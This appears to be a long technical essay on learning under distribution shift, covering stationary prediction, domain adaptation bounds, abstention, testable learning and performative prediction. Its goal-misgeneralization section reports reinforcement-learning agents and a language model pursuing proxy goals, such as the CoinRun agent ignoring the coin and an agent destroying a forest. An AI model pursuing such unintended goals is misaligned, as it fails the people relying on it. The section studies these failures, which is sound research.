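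Forecasters who use stationary models for human language and markets know that neither is stationary, but they hope that some stationary model will be good enough. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary...*, made this hope precise by asking whether a single predictor succeeds on every source for which at least one stationary ergodic model has an average error that goes to zero.

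The set of stationary sources is so large that every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, however erratic, has a stationary model that predicts it almost perfectly. One such model is a Markov chain whose state labels store the sequence. The chain moves from state $j$ to state $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$, otherwise returns to state 1, and prints the $j$th symbol of the sequence whenever it is in state $j$. It has a stationary version, which gives the first $n$ symbols a probability of at least a constant divided by $(n+1)^2$. Its total loss over a million symbols is only about 41 bits.

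For every predictor, there is a sequence it predicts badly: the one in which each symbol is whichever the predictor considers less likely. The predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on this sequence. The assumption that some stationary model would predict well is therefore too weak to support learning. A universal predictor does exist if the good model has only finitely many hidden states, so the obstacle lies in models with unlimited memory in which to store the sequence.

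### Hanneke's condition

A learner often needs only to give the right response to each input it receives, which is easier than predicting the whole sequence. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks which input sequences make this possible. An unknown function $f^\star$ determines the correct response to every input. The learner sees the correct responses to the first $n$ inputs but not to later ones. It succeeds if, for every $f^\star$, its long-run average loss goes to zero as $n$ grows.

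Hanneke's condition allows new kinds of input to keep appearing forever, but limits how often they do. All possible inputs can be sorted into categories, even infinitely many, and some of these categories may not have appeared after $n$ inputs. Learning is possible exactly when, for every way of sorting, the long-run share of inputs from these missing categories shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

To write this formally, let $\hat\mu(A)$ be the long-run share of inputs that fall in a set $A$. Since the share may never settle, the definition uses its upper limit:

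$$\hat\mu(A)=\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[X_t\in A]$$

The condition is that for every sequence of sets $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\cdots$ with no point in common to all of them,

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A_k)]=0$$

Every stationary process satisfies this condition, ergodic or not, and so do many non-stationary ones. Suppose a classifier sees one picture twice, then another six times, then the first again 18 times, and so on, with each run three times as long as the last. The first picture's share of the inputs so far keeps swinging between less than a third and more than two-thirds, so it has no long-run average, but a classifier that has seen both pictures with their labels has nothing left to learn. The condition fails if the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., each appearing once, because every later input is new and an arbitrary $f^\star$ can assign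 it any response.

Hanneke distinguishes learners that stop changing after the $n$ labeled examples from learners that keep adjusting to the unlabeled inputs they meet in use. Both kinds can succeed on exactly the same processes. But if the inputs can take a continuum of values, no single method that stops changing works for all of these processes, so the method has to be suited to the process. Hanneke constructs one method that keeps adjusting and works wherever learning is possible.

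The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, works for independent draws from any distribution but can fail on other data if it is frozen. In Hanneke's counterexample, the inputs alternate between two regions in ever longer stretches. During each stretch, most inputs come from one region, while a sparse, evenly spaced set of exceptional points appears in the other. A rule frozen at the end of a stretch has seen far more exceptions than ordinary cases in the less-visited region, so it mislabels nearly all of that region and gets almost every prediction wrong when the inputs return there. Hanneke's remedy is to check candidate predictors against earlier portions of the record as well as the whole.

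A learner that continues to receive correct responses can do better still. For example, the world might pass through eras, each twice as long as the last, and each era might bring one new kind of input whose correct response is unrelated to anything before. A learner that is corrected after each mistake makes one mistake per era, or about 20 in a million steps. Without corrections, it has to guess for nearly the whole future, however many unlabeled inputs it studies.

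These results assume that the right response to a given input never changes and that the inputs don't depend on what the learner does. They describe what happens in the limit and give no error bound for a given $n$. Hanneke also proves that if the number of possible inputs is infinite, no statistical test can reliably tell whether a process meets the condition for learning, even with unlimited observations.

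### A bound for the next step

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, do give a margin of error, and they require neither stationarity nor mixing. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_T$ be the record so far, and let $f$ be the loss of a candidate model, between 0 and $M$. The forecaster assigns a weight $q_t$ to each past observation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

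$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1^T]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t f(Z_t)+\operatorname{disc}(q)+2\alpha+M\lVert q\rVert_2\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_\alpha}{\delta}}$$

The left side is the expected loss at the next step of this particular history. The first term on the right is the weighted average of past losses, which the forecaster can calculate. The last two terms account for chance and for the variety of candidate models. $N_\alpha$ is roughly the number of distinct models if one ignores differences in loss smaller than $\alpha$.

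For a single model with equal weights on 10,000 observations, these terms come to about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, twice Hoeffding's margin for independent draws. Putting all the weight on the last 100 observations, which may be more relevant, widens the margin to about 24 points.

The remaining term, the discrepancy, measures how far the next step departs from the weighted past:

$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1^T]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t\,\mathbb{E}[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1^{t-1}]\Big)$$

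The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any candidate's expected loss at the next step exceeds the weighted average of its expected losses at earlier steps. It is zero for independent draws from one distribution, and it can also be zero for a changing process if the weights are right. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a random walk around a circle in which the chance of stepping left depends on the current position. Equal weights generally produce a positive discrepancy, but it falls to zero if only past steps from the walker's current position are given weight.

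The discrepancy also depends on the candidate models. A change in the data adds to the discrepancy only if it raises the loss of at least one candidate, so this measure is less pessimistic than one that compares entire distributions.

To calculate the discrepancy, however, the forecaster would need to know the distribution of an observation that hasn't happened yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri use the last $s$ observations as a substitute for the next one. The discrepancy is then at most the sum of two parts. The first compares the recent past with the weighted past, and the forecaster can estimate it from the record. The second compares the next step with the recent past, so it can't be estimated from the record. If the probability of any event changes by at most $\gamma$ per step, and losses lie between 0 and $M$, the second part is at most $(s+1)M\gamma/2$. With 1,000 recent observations, losses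 between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ equal to one in 100,000, this limit is about half a percentage point.

The discrepancy can be estimated if change is gradual and its rate is reliably known, but not if the next step may break with the recent past, as when a new law or product changes what people do overnight. Even steady drift limits accuracy. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result by Barve and Long for independent observations from a drifting distribution, which gives a lower bound on the error of about $(v\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a family of models is, and $\gamma$ is the drift per step. For $v=1$ and a drift of one in a million per step, the bound is around one percentage point, and more data won't lower it because old data become outdated as fast as new data arrive.

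### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

These theorems bear directly on the much stronger claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, and their argument centers on non-ergodicity. The paper defends their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called formidable and credited with an original master argument.

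The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that a computer can only execute a model that a person or a training process has found, so faster hardware doesn't help where no adequate model can be found. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that evolve, respond to context, never reach equilibrium and have no fixed list of possible states. Such systems behave non-ergodically, so the data a model receives in use come from a distribution $Q$ that differs from the distribution $P$ of its training data. Low empirical risk then guarantees nothing about later performance. The argument concludes that no sample of the past can be adequate, so no adequate model of human intelligence can be learned from one.

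Landgrebe and Smith answer two familiar objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that this theorem concerns a fixed function on a bounded domain and doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. They reply that nobody could measure the state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one trajectory. Both replies are sound within limits, since the existence of a model in principle is no evidence that anyone can obtain it.

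The argument is weak where it infers from non-ergodicity that $P$ and $Q$ differ. Landgrebe and Smith define a process as non-ergodic if its time average can differ from its ensemble average, and the coin drawn once from a bag fits that definition. Yet if a model is trained on that coin's first 10,000 tosses and deployed on the next 10,000, its training and deployment data have the same distribution. Conversely, all histories of the shop with regular seasons share one long-run average, but a model trained in winter and used in summer receives data from a different distribution. Non-ergodicity causes a shift when deployment moves to another component, as when someone trains a model on one coin and uses it to bet on the other. Whether this describes an AI system depends on where its data came from and where it will be used.

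They come close to conceding the point. They discuss a repeated gamble that is non-ergodic in wealth but easy to model, and respond that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. That may well be right, but then the obstacle is complexity, or the lack of a stable law, rather than non-ergodicity.

Another problem with their formula for the shift is that it treats $P$ and $Q$ as sets, so it means only that deployment contains cases that training did not. This is true of almost any useful model, including those for which the standard guarantee holds, because cases can be new while the distribution stays the same. For example, independent measurements of people's heights, taken to enough decimal places, never repeat, but Hoeffding's inequality still applies to them.

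Adequate models may still be attainable even if $Q$ differs from $P$. Hanneke's alternating pictures have no stable frequencies but are easy to learn, and Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound can be tight for a changing process if the weights are well chosen. A useful model also needn't capture the whole system. Shalizi and Kontorovich cite an old paper in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the ergodic decomposition to argue that weather forecasters neither need nor benefit from a full dynamical model of the weather.

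The impossibility theorems rule out only a method that works for every process. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about general intelligence would need a proof that one specific process, the human world, defeats every model anyone could obtain. Moreover, the proof with the ladder applies to any rule that turns a past into a forecast, whether a computer or a brain carries it out. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, non-ergodicity doesn't prevent adequate responses, and something else must explain the difference between brains and machines. They could say that training will never find whatever it is that brains do, but ergodic theory provides no evidence for such a limit on training.

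Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly objected that the book shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and leaves open whether other kinds of theory could succeed. The 2026 paper partly accepts this, since it grants that simulation could be possible in principle even if the models are unobtainable in practice. But it still claims that no machine will ever succeed, and an argument from today's methods can't establish that.

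Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction. They expect evaluations with fresh, held-out data to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, that were absent from training. Six weeks later, on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This question in the theory of computation had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. No training set could have contained a proof that nobody had found, so the prediction is false as a general statement about new sequences.

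A defender could fairly reply that mathematics is a special case, while Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with open environments. The rules of mathematics don't change, and a proof checker can show at once whether an attempt has worked. The proofs therefore refute the claim about new sequences, but they don't settle how well a model performs when the rules change. Evidence from open environments is more mixed. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues, for example, were mostly useful but occasionally very wrong.

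The part of the argument that survives is Kaur's point that clean tests put no limit on later risk without some assumption that connects $Q$ to $P$. Past data cannot establish that assumption, as Hanneke's result on testing and the unobservable half of the discrepancy both show. If human affairs change in ways that past records give no sign of, as North and Davidson thought, the unobservable half could be as large as the worst possible loss. Finding out how large it is requires asking what changes between training and deployment, and how much.

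## When deployment data differ from training data

The simplest change between training and deployment is one that the model did not cause. For example, a company might train a system on one population and use it on another. The distribution $Q$ of deployment cases then differs from the training distribution $P$, but $Q$ is the same whichever model the company releases. No guarantee carries over automatically from $P$ to $Q$, but the theory identifies fairly exactly what a developer would have to know to get one.

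### Changed inputs and changed answers

Suppose each case consists of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. Its probability is the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input doesn't, so $Q(x)$ differs from $P(x)$ while $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. In concept shift, the correct answers change. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko et al., 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a person's work email and is then used on their home computer. The filter may discard messages from friends because they look unlike anything in the work mailbox. This is covariate shift, since the owner's idea of spam hasn't changed. If the owner gets tired of a newsletter, a message that used to be welcome becomes spam, which is concept shift.

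The kind of shift can depend on what information the model receives. Suppose an office agent may send emails without approval, but its employer later starts requiring approval. If the new rule appears in the agent's instructions, the agent's inputs have changed, but the correct response to each complete input has not. If nobody tells the agent about the rule, the same input now requires a different response.

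### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a model $h$ under $Q$ by its error under $P$ plus two further terms. If the developer chooses $h$ from a family of candidates $\mathcal H$, then

$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H}$ depends on how often pairs of candidates disagree, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single model for both distributions:

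$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_P(h\ne h')-\Pr_Q(h\ne h')\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big(R_P(h')+R_Q(h')\big)$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate under $Q$ is at most their disagreement rate under $P$ plus half the divergence. Under $P$, they can only disagree where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most $R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

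Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of training cases, half the divergence is 0.20, and some model in the family has a combined error of 0.02. The error in deployment is at most $0.01+0.20+0.02=0.23$.

The developer can measure the error under $P$ with labeled cases, whose correct answers are known. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabeled inputs from both distributions. Redko and colleagues explain that this amounts to training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, using only rules of the form "these two candidates disagree here". If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of the inputs from each set, half the divergence is 0.20. Guessing would misclassify 50%, so even a shift that is hard to detect can add 20 percentage points to the bound.

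The estimate also needs a lot of data. For a family with VC dimension 10 and 95% confidence, the theorem adds a margin of about 7 percentage points with a million unlabeled inputs from each distribution, and 57 points with 10,000. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the bound is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter. Like the discrepancy in Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound, the divergence reflects a change only if it affects the candidate models.

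We can't estimate $\lambda$ from any number of unlabeled inputs, because it depends on the correct answers under $Q$. When "cat" and "dog" swap meanings, as in the earlier example, the divergence is zero, but every model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$ and the bound is useless. An earlier version of the bound, which Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 2*, has separate terms for how far the inputs have moved and how much the correct answers have changed.

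### Impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift alone does not guarantee success for a learner with labeled cases from $P$ and unlabeled inputs from $Q$. The divergence and $\lambda$ must also both be small for success to be guaranteed.

An example in the survey by Redko and colleagues shows why a small divergence between training and deployment data does not guarantee accuracy in deployment. Picture a street of 1,000 houses. The training data come from the odd-numbered houses, which have no gas heating, and the model is deployed on the even-numbered houses, which all have it. Every candidate model picks a house number and predicts gas below it and no gas from there on. Each house's heating stays the same, so covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the street contains almost the same share of the odd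 houses as of the even ones, so half the divergence is only about 0.002. Yet a model that is right about all the odd houses is wrong about all the even ones.

A small $\lambda$ isn't enough either. Suppose all the training houses have numbers below 400 and have gas, and deployment involves houses 600 to 700. The true cutoff, above which houses have no gas, could be 500 or 800. In both cases some model is perfect for the whole street, so $\lambda=0$, and the learner receives exactly the same data, including the same unlabeled house numbers. Whatever it predicts for houses 600 to 700, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. So in at least one of the cases, it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about half or more of the deployment houses. Choosing between models that agree on everything $P$ can produce and differ elsewhere requires an assumption beyond the data, such as a preference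 for simpler rules, and that assumption may be wrong.

When the inputs of $P$ and $Q$ do overlap, statisticians often reweight the training cases to resemble deployment. Under covariate shift, if every input that occurs under $Q$ can also occur under $P$, then

$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(h,x)\right]$$

This formula is exact, but it can require more data than anyone has. If a type of request makes up one in 10,000 training cases and a tenth of deployment cases, each such example has a weight of 1,000, and a test set of 10,000 contains only one on average. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

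Unlabeled inputs from $Q$ are still useful. Redko and colleagues describe a theorem about learners that must choose from a fixed family of models. In a one-dimensional version, the training inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have correct labels 1, 0 and 1, and a model with a single cutoff can get only two of them right. If deployment involves only $-1$ and $0$, the model should misclassify $1$, and if it involves only $0$ and $1$, the model should misclassify $-1$. No amount of labeled training data can show which case applies, but a few unlabeled deployment inputs can. But *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, proves that even under very strong assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ relate, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of those data can be unlabeled.

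### Goal misgeneralization

The same problem can affect the goal an agent learns through reinforcement learning. Two goals may earn the same reward in every training situation but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

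Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still skillfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

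A program generated each training level, so the levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In a maze game, they varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in the upper right corner, but the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. Variation therefore helps when it makes the intended goal and its substitute lead to clearly different rewards.

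Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples in which the model asks the user for the values of two unknown variables in an arithmetic problem and then gives the answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior, so they don't need to assume that the model represents a goal internally.

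In two of their other experiments, the agent itself caused the shift. The first is a grid game in which an agent collects apples, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When it then played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left less time for collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Shields had never earned any reward, so in principle the short episodes contained enough information to identify the intended goal. Misgeneralization can therefore occur even when the training data distinguish the goals, if the distinction makes too little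 difference to the reward.

The other game has no separate training phase. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was competent, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down every tree, so later learning could not restore the forest.

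Both papers come from an earlier generation of AI. They show that this type of failure is possible, but not how common it is in current systems. More recent tests of language models, discussed later, address how common it is. Theoretical work has also advanced on how much variety training needs and how an agent could recognize that its training no longer determines what to do.

### How many training environments are enough

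In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study a learner that receives data from several environments, which they call domains, and must do well in new ones without further training. Each domain is a probability distribution over cases. The training domains and the new ones are all drawn independently from the same distribution over domains. The learner succeeds if its error exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in at most a small share $\gamma$ of all domains.

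The number of domains needed depends on how well the candidate models can tell them apart. Take a set of domains and split it in two in any way. If, for every split, some candidate has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ throughout one part and above $\tau$ throughout the other, the candidates are said to shatter the set. The margin $\alpha$ separates clear successes from clear failures. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set they can shatter. Provided some candidate does well enough in every domain, Dwork and colleagues prove that after $n$ training domains, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

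$$\gamma\le O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly larger collection of domains. The share of bad domains therefore falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Once a developer has enough data from each domain to measure errors accurately, more data from the same domains doesn't reduce this share. By the rule of three, if a developer settles on a model before testing it and finds no problems in 30 randomly chosen environments, up to about 10% of environments could still be bad, however many conversations the developer tested in each one.

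The learner also has to combine the domains correctly. Suppose one model has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Standard training on the pooled data picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the model with the lowest error in its worst training domain, which is the first model.

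Their theorem assumes that environments, rather than individual cases, are drawn independently. It applies to a new hospital if the training hospitals were a random sample of hospitals, but not to a new kind of institution that the sampling could never have selected.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions under which a model is optimal in every domain. It distinguishes features that determine the correct answer from those that merely accompany it. It is sufficient that the model is optimal in all the training domains and that those domains together include every combination of the two kinds of feature. This helps explain the CoinRun result, because random placement in 2% of levels makes every combination of coin position and level layout possible, and the second condition depends only on which combinations can occur. But the theory assumes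 unlimited data from each domain, and in the experiment more randomization worked better.

Vuong and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such sufficient conditions from a limited number of training domains. They say this partly explains why specialized methods for domain generalization have not consistently outperformed ordinary training on pooled data. Those methods push models toward a sufficient condition, which can make them violate a necessary one, such as keeping all the information that determines the answer.

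### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A guarantee becomes possible again if the model is allowed not to answer. In PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner receives labeled cases from $P$ and unlabeled inputs from $Q$, and produces a model that can answer or abstain. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, state the two requirements. With high probability over the samples,

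$$\Pr_Q(\text{answers and is wrong})\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_P(\text{abstains})\le\varepsilon$$

The first requirement limits wrong answers on deployment inputs, and the second prevents the model from meeting the first by never answering. The second applies to the training distribution $P$ because the deployment distribution $Q$ might consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs, in which case the model should always abstain. The model's abstention rate in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If that distance is 0.20 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the model abstains on at most 21% of deployment inputs and answers at most 1% of them wrongly.

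That 1% is a share of all deployment inputs, including those the model doesn't answer. If $Q$ is so unfamiliar that the model answers only 2% of them, half of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Kalai and Kanade give an example with four points, which can be pictured as north, south, east and west on a compass. Each candidate model is a line through the center with one side labeled positive. The training inputs are north and south. Deployment adds east and west, and all four are equally common there. A line that correctly separates north from south can put east on either side, so a PQ learner should answer for north and south and abstain for east and west. It then makes no mistakes but abstains on half of the deployment inputs, while a model that always answered could be wrong on that half.

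Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, finds such inputs by training one model and then searching for others that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the deployment sample. The final model abstains where the answers differ. As the impossibility argument shows, data from $P$ can't determine which of these models is right, but comparing their answers identifies the inputs where the choice of model matters.

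The search can take a very long time to run, and later research has mainly aimed to speed it up. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give much faster algorithms for several families of models. One family consists of DNF formulas, which are lists of $s$ alternative conditions, each a combination of yes-or-no features. With $d$ such features, the best earlier running time was roughly $d^{\sqrt s}$, and theirs is $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$.

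The method fits a model to the training data, then looks for a polynomial, a weighted sum of products of features, that tends to be much larger on the deployment inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search. Each round removes a much larger share of the deployment inputs than of the training inputs, so the model still answers most inputs like those in the training data.

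They also give a guarantee for cases where no candidate is perfect. Suppose the best joint model is wrong on 0.1% of cases under $P$, the lowest rate of any candidate, and on 1% under $Q$. If the developer lets the model abstain on up to 10% of training inputs, the bound on wrong answers in deployment is about 3%, but if the limit is 1%, the bound is about 21%. These results assume a training distribution with a known mathematical form, such as features that behave like independent fair coin flips, so they don't apply directly to a language model.

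### Testing a sample and refusing to deploy

A developer can also accept or reject a whole deployment at once. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proposes an algorithm that examines labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either rejects the deployment or accepts it and produces a model. If the algorithm accepts, the model's error under $Q$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability (soundness). If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm must accept with high probability (completeness). The developer doesn't need to assume anything about how the inputs have shifted.

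One version of the test compares moments, the averages of products of features. If all the moments up to a chosen degree nearly match, any low-degree polynomial that predicts well in training will also predict well in deployment, as long as the correct answers are the same in both. On the compass, the average squared north–south coordinate is 1 in training and ½ in deployment, so the algorithm would give no answers, even for north and south, which a PQ learner would handle correctly.

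A successful PQ learner can always serve as a test of this kind, because a developer can refuse deployment if the learner abstains too often on the sample. Such a test can't always serve as a PQ learner, however. The basic definition of completeness permits an algorithm to reject any change in the inputs, even a harmless one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues address this with a tolerant version that must accept when the training and deployment distributions are close.

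Testing can be much harder than ordinary learning. For monotone functions, where switching a feature on can never change the answer from yes to no, Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm that does this testing takes time exponential in the number of features $d$. Ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt d$.

Abstention and testing both use only the inputs from $Q$, so neither can detect a change in the correct answers. For example, if the employer changes the rule about sending emails without telling the agent, the agent's inputs still pass every test. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the kind they study can avoid an error that grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

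### Imitating an expert in a changed environment

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that take many actions in a row, where each action affects what the agent encounters next. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the same expert's situations in the deployment environment. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they used the steering wheel. The dynamics, which determine what follows each action, may differ in any way between the two environments.

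The algorithm, SeqRejectron, collects the policies that match the expert's recorded actions in every training situation. It picks one to run and a few others to serve as validators. In deployment, the agent follows the chosen policy until a validator would do something different, and then stops. A CoinRun agent with "go right" as its policy and "get the coin" as a validator would stop as soon as the two rules required different moves. This works only if the intended rule is among the candidates and the algorithm selects validators that differ from the chosen policy when the intended rule does.

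For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues bound both the chance that the agent stops in the training environment and the extra cost, relative to the expert, that it incurs before stopping in deployment. The amount of data required doesn't grow with the length of a task if the total possible cost and the number of candidate policies stay the same, but it can still be large. With a million candidate policies, their bound requires about 2.1 million recordings from each environment to ensure with 95% confidence that the chance of stopping is at most 10% and the extra cost is at most 10% of the highest possible cost of a task. For policies that choose actions at random, as language models usually do, the agent instead keeps a running total of how far the validators' action probabilities differ from its own, and more data is required.

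The guarantee does not cover any harm that arises after the agent stops. A car that pulls over in a blizzard may be safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. The agent could instead ask a mentor for help, an option discussed below with irreversible errors.

### Needing a sample of the future

All three methods require a sample of deployment data before the model goes into use. Such a sample is often available when the shift has an outside cause. The owner of the spam filter can supply a week of home email, and a hospital can supply recent scans before anyone has diagnosed them.

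Goel and colleagues' method can even handle some shifts that the agent causes, because the expert would have caused them too. As long as the agent acts as the expert would, it encounters the same kinds of situations. For example, recordings of an expert who had destroyed all the monsters would include the monster-free world that the agent trained on short episodes had hardly seen. But the method only works if somebody has already done the task well in the deployment environment and that environment doesn't change in response to the agent's release.

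If releasing the model creates $Q$, no sample of it exists beforehand. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, which learns to lend to applicants in Oxford shoes, collects unlabeled data on new applicants in the week before launch and runs a test of the kind Klivans and colleagues propose. Nobody has had a reason to change shoes yet, so the applicants' distribution is still $P$, and completeness requires the test to accept with high probability. The guarantee then covers people who dress as applicants did before the launch, but the new lending rule gives applicants a reason to switch to Oxford shoes.

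## Retraining on data the model has changed

Once applicants have changed their shoes to suit the bank's lending rule, the bank can train a second model on their data, release it, and wait for applicants to react again. Retraining on recent data is the usual response to any distribution shift. When the model itself causes the shift, each retrained model changes the data again, so the process may never settle.

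### Forecasts that change the outcome

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that statistics could never make economic forecasting work. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome. Suppose a party gets 40% of the vote plus a fifth of the share pollsters forecast, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 50% is then correct. If the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast is correct. The graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must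 meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. People revise their expectations when a policy changes, so a relationship estimated from past data may disappear.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning with a paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and call this function the distribution map. The parameters then affect a model's risk in two ways, through its predictions and through the data:

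$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

This is the performative risk. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ is the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A developer who retrains a stable model gets the same model back.

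Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. Their example also works as a story about loans. Half of a lender's applicants have savings and half don't. On standard terms, 70% of those with savings repay, and 30% of those without. The model predicts a repayment rate of $0.5+\theta$ for applicants with savings and $0.5-\theta$ for the rest. Applicants with higher predictions get better terms, so each point by which a prediction departs from 50% moves the true rate by $b$ points in the same direction. With $\mu=0.2$ for the original gap from 50%,

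$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-b},\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2b}$$

For $b=0.2$, the stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and these match the true rates. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, while the true rates are about 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' rates further apart and make their behavior easier to predict.

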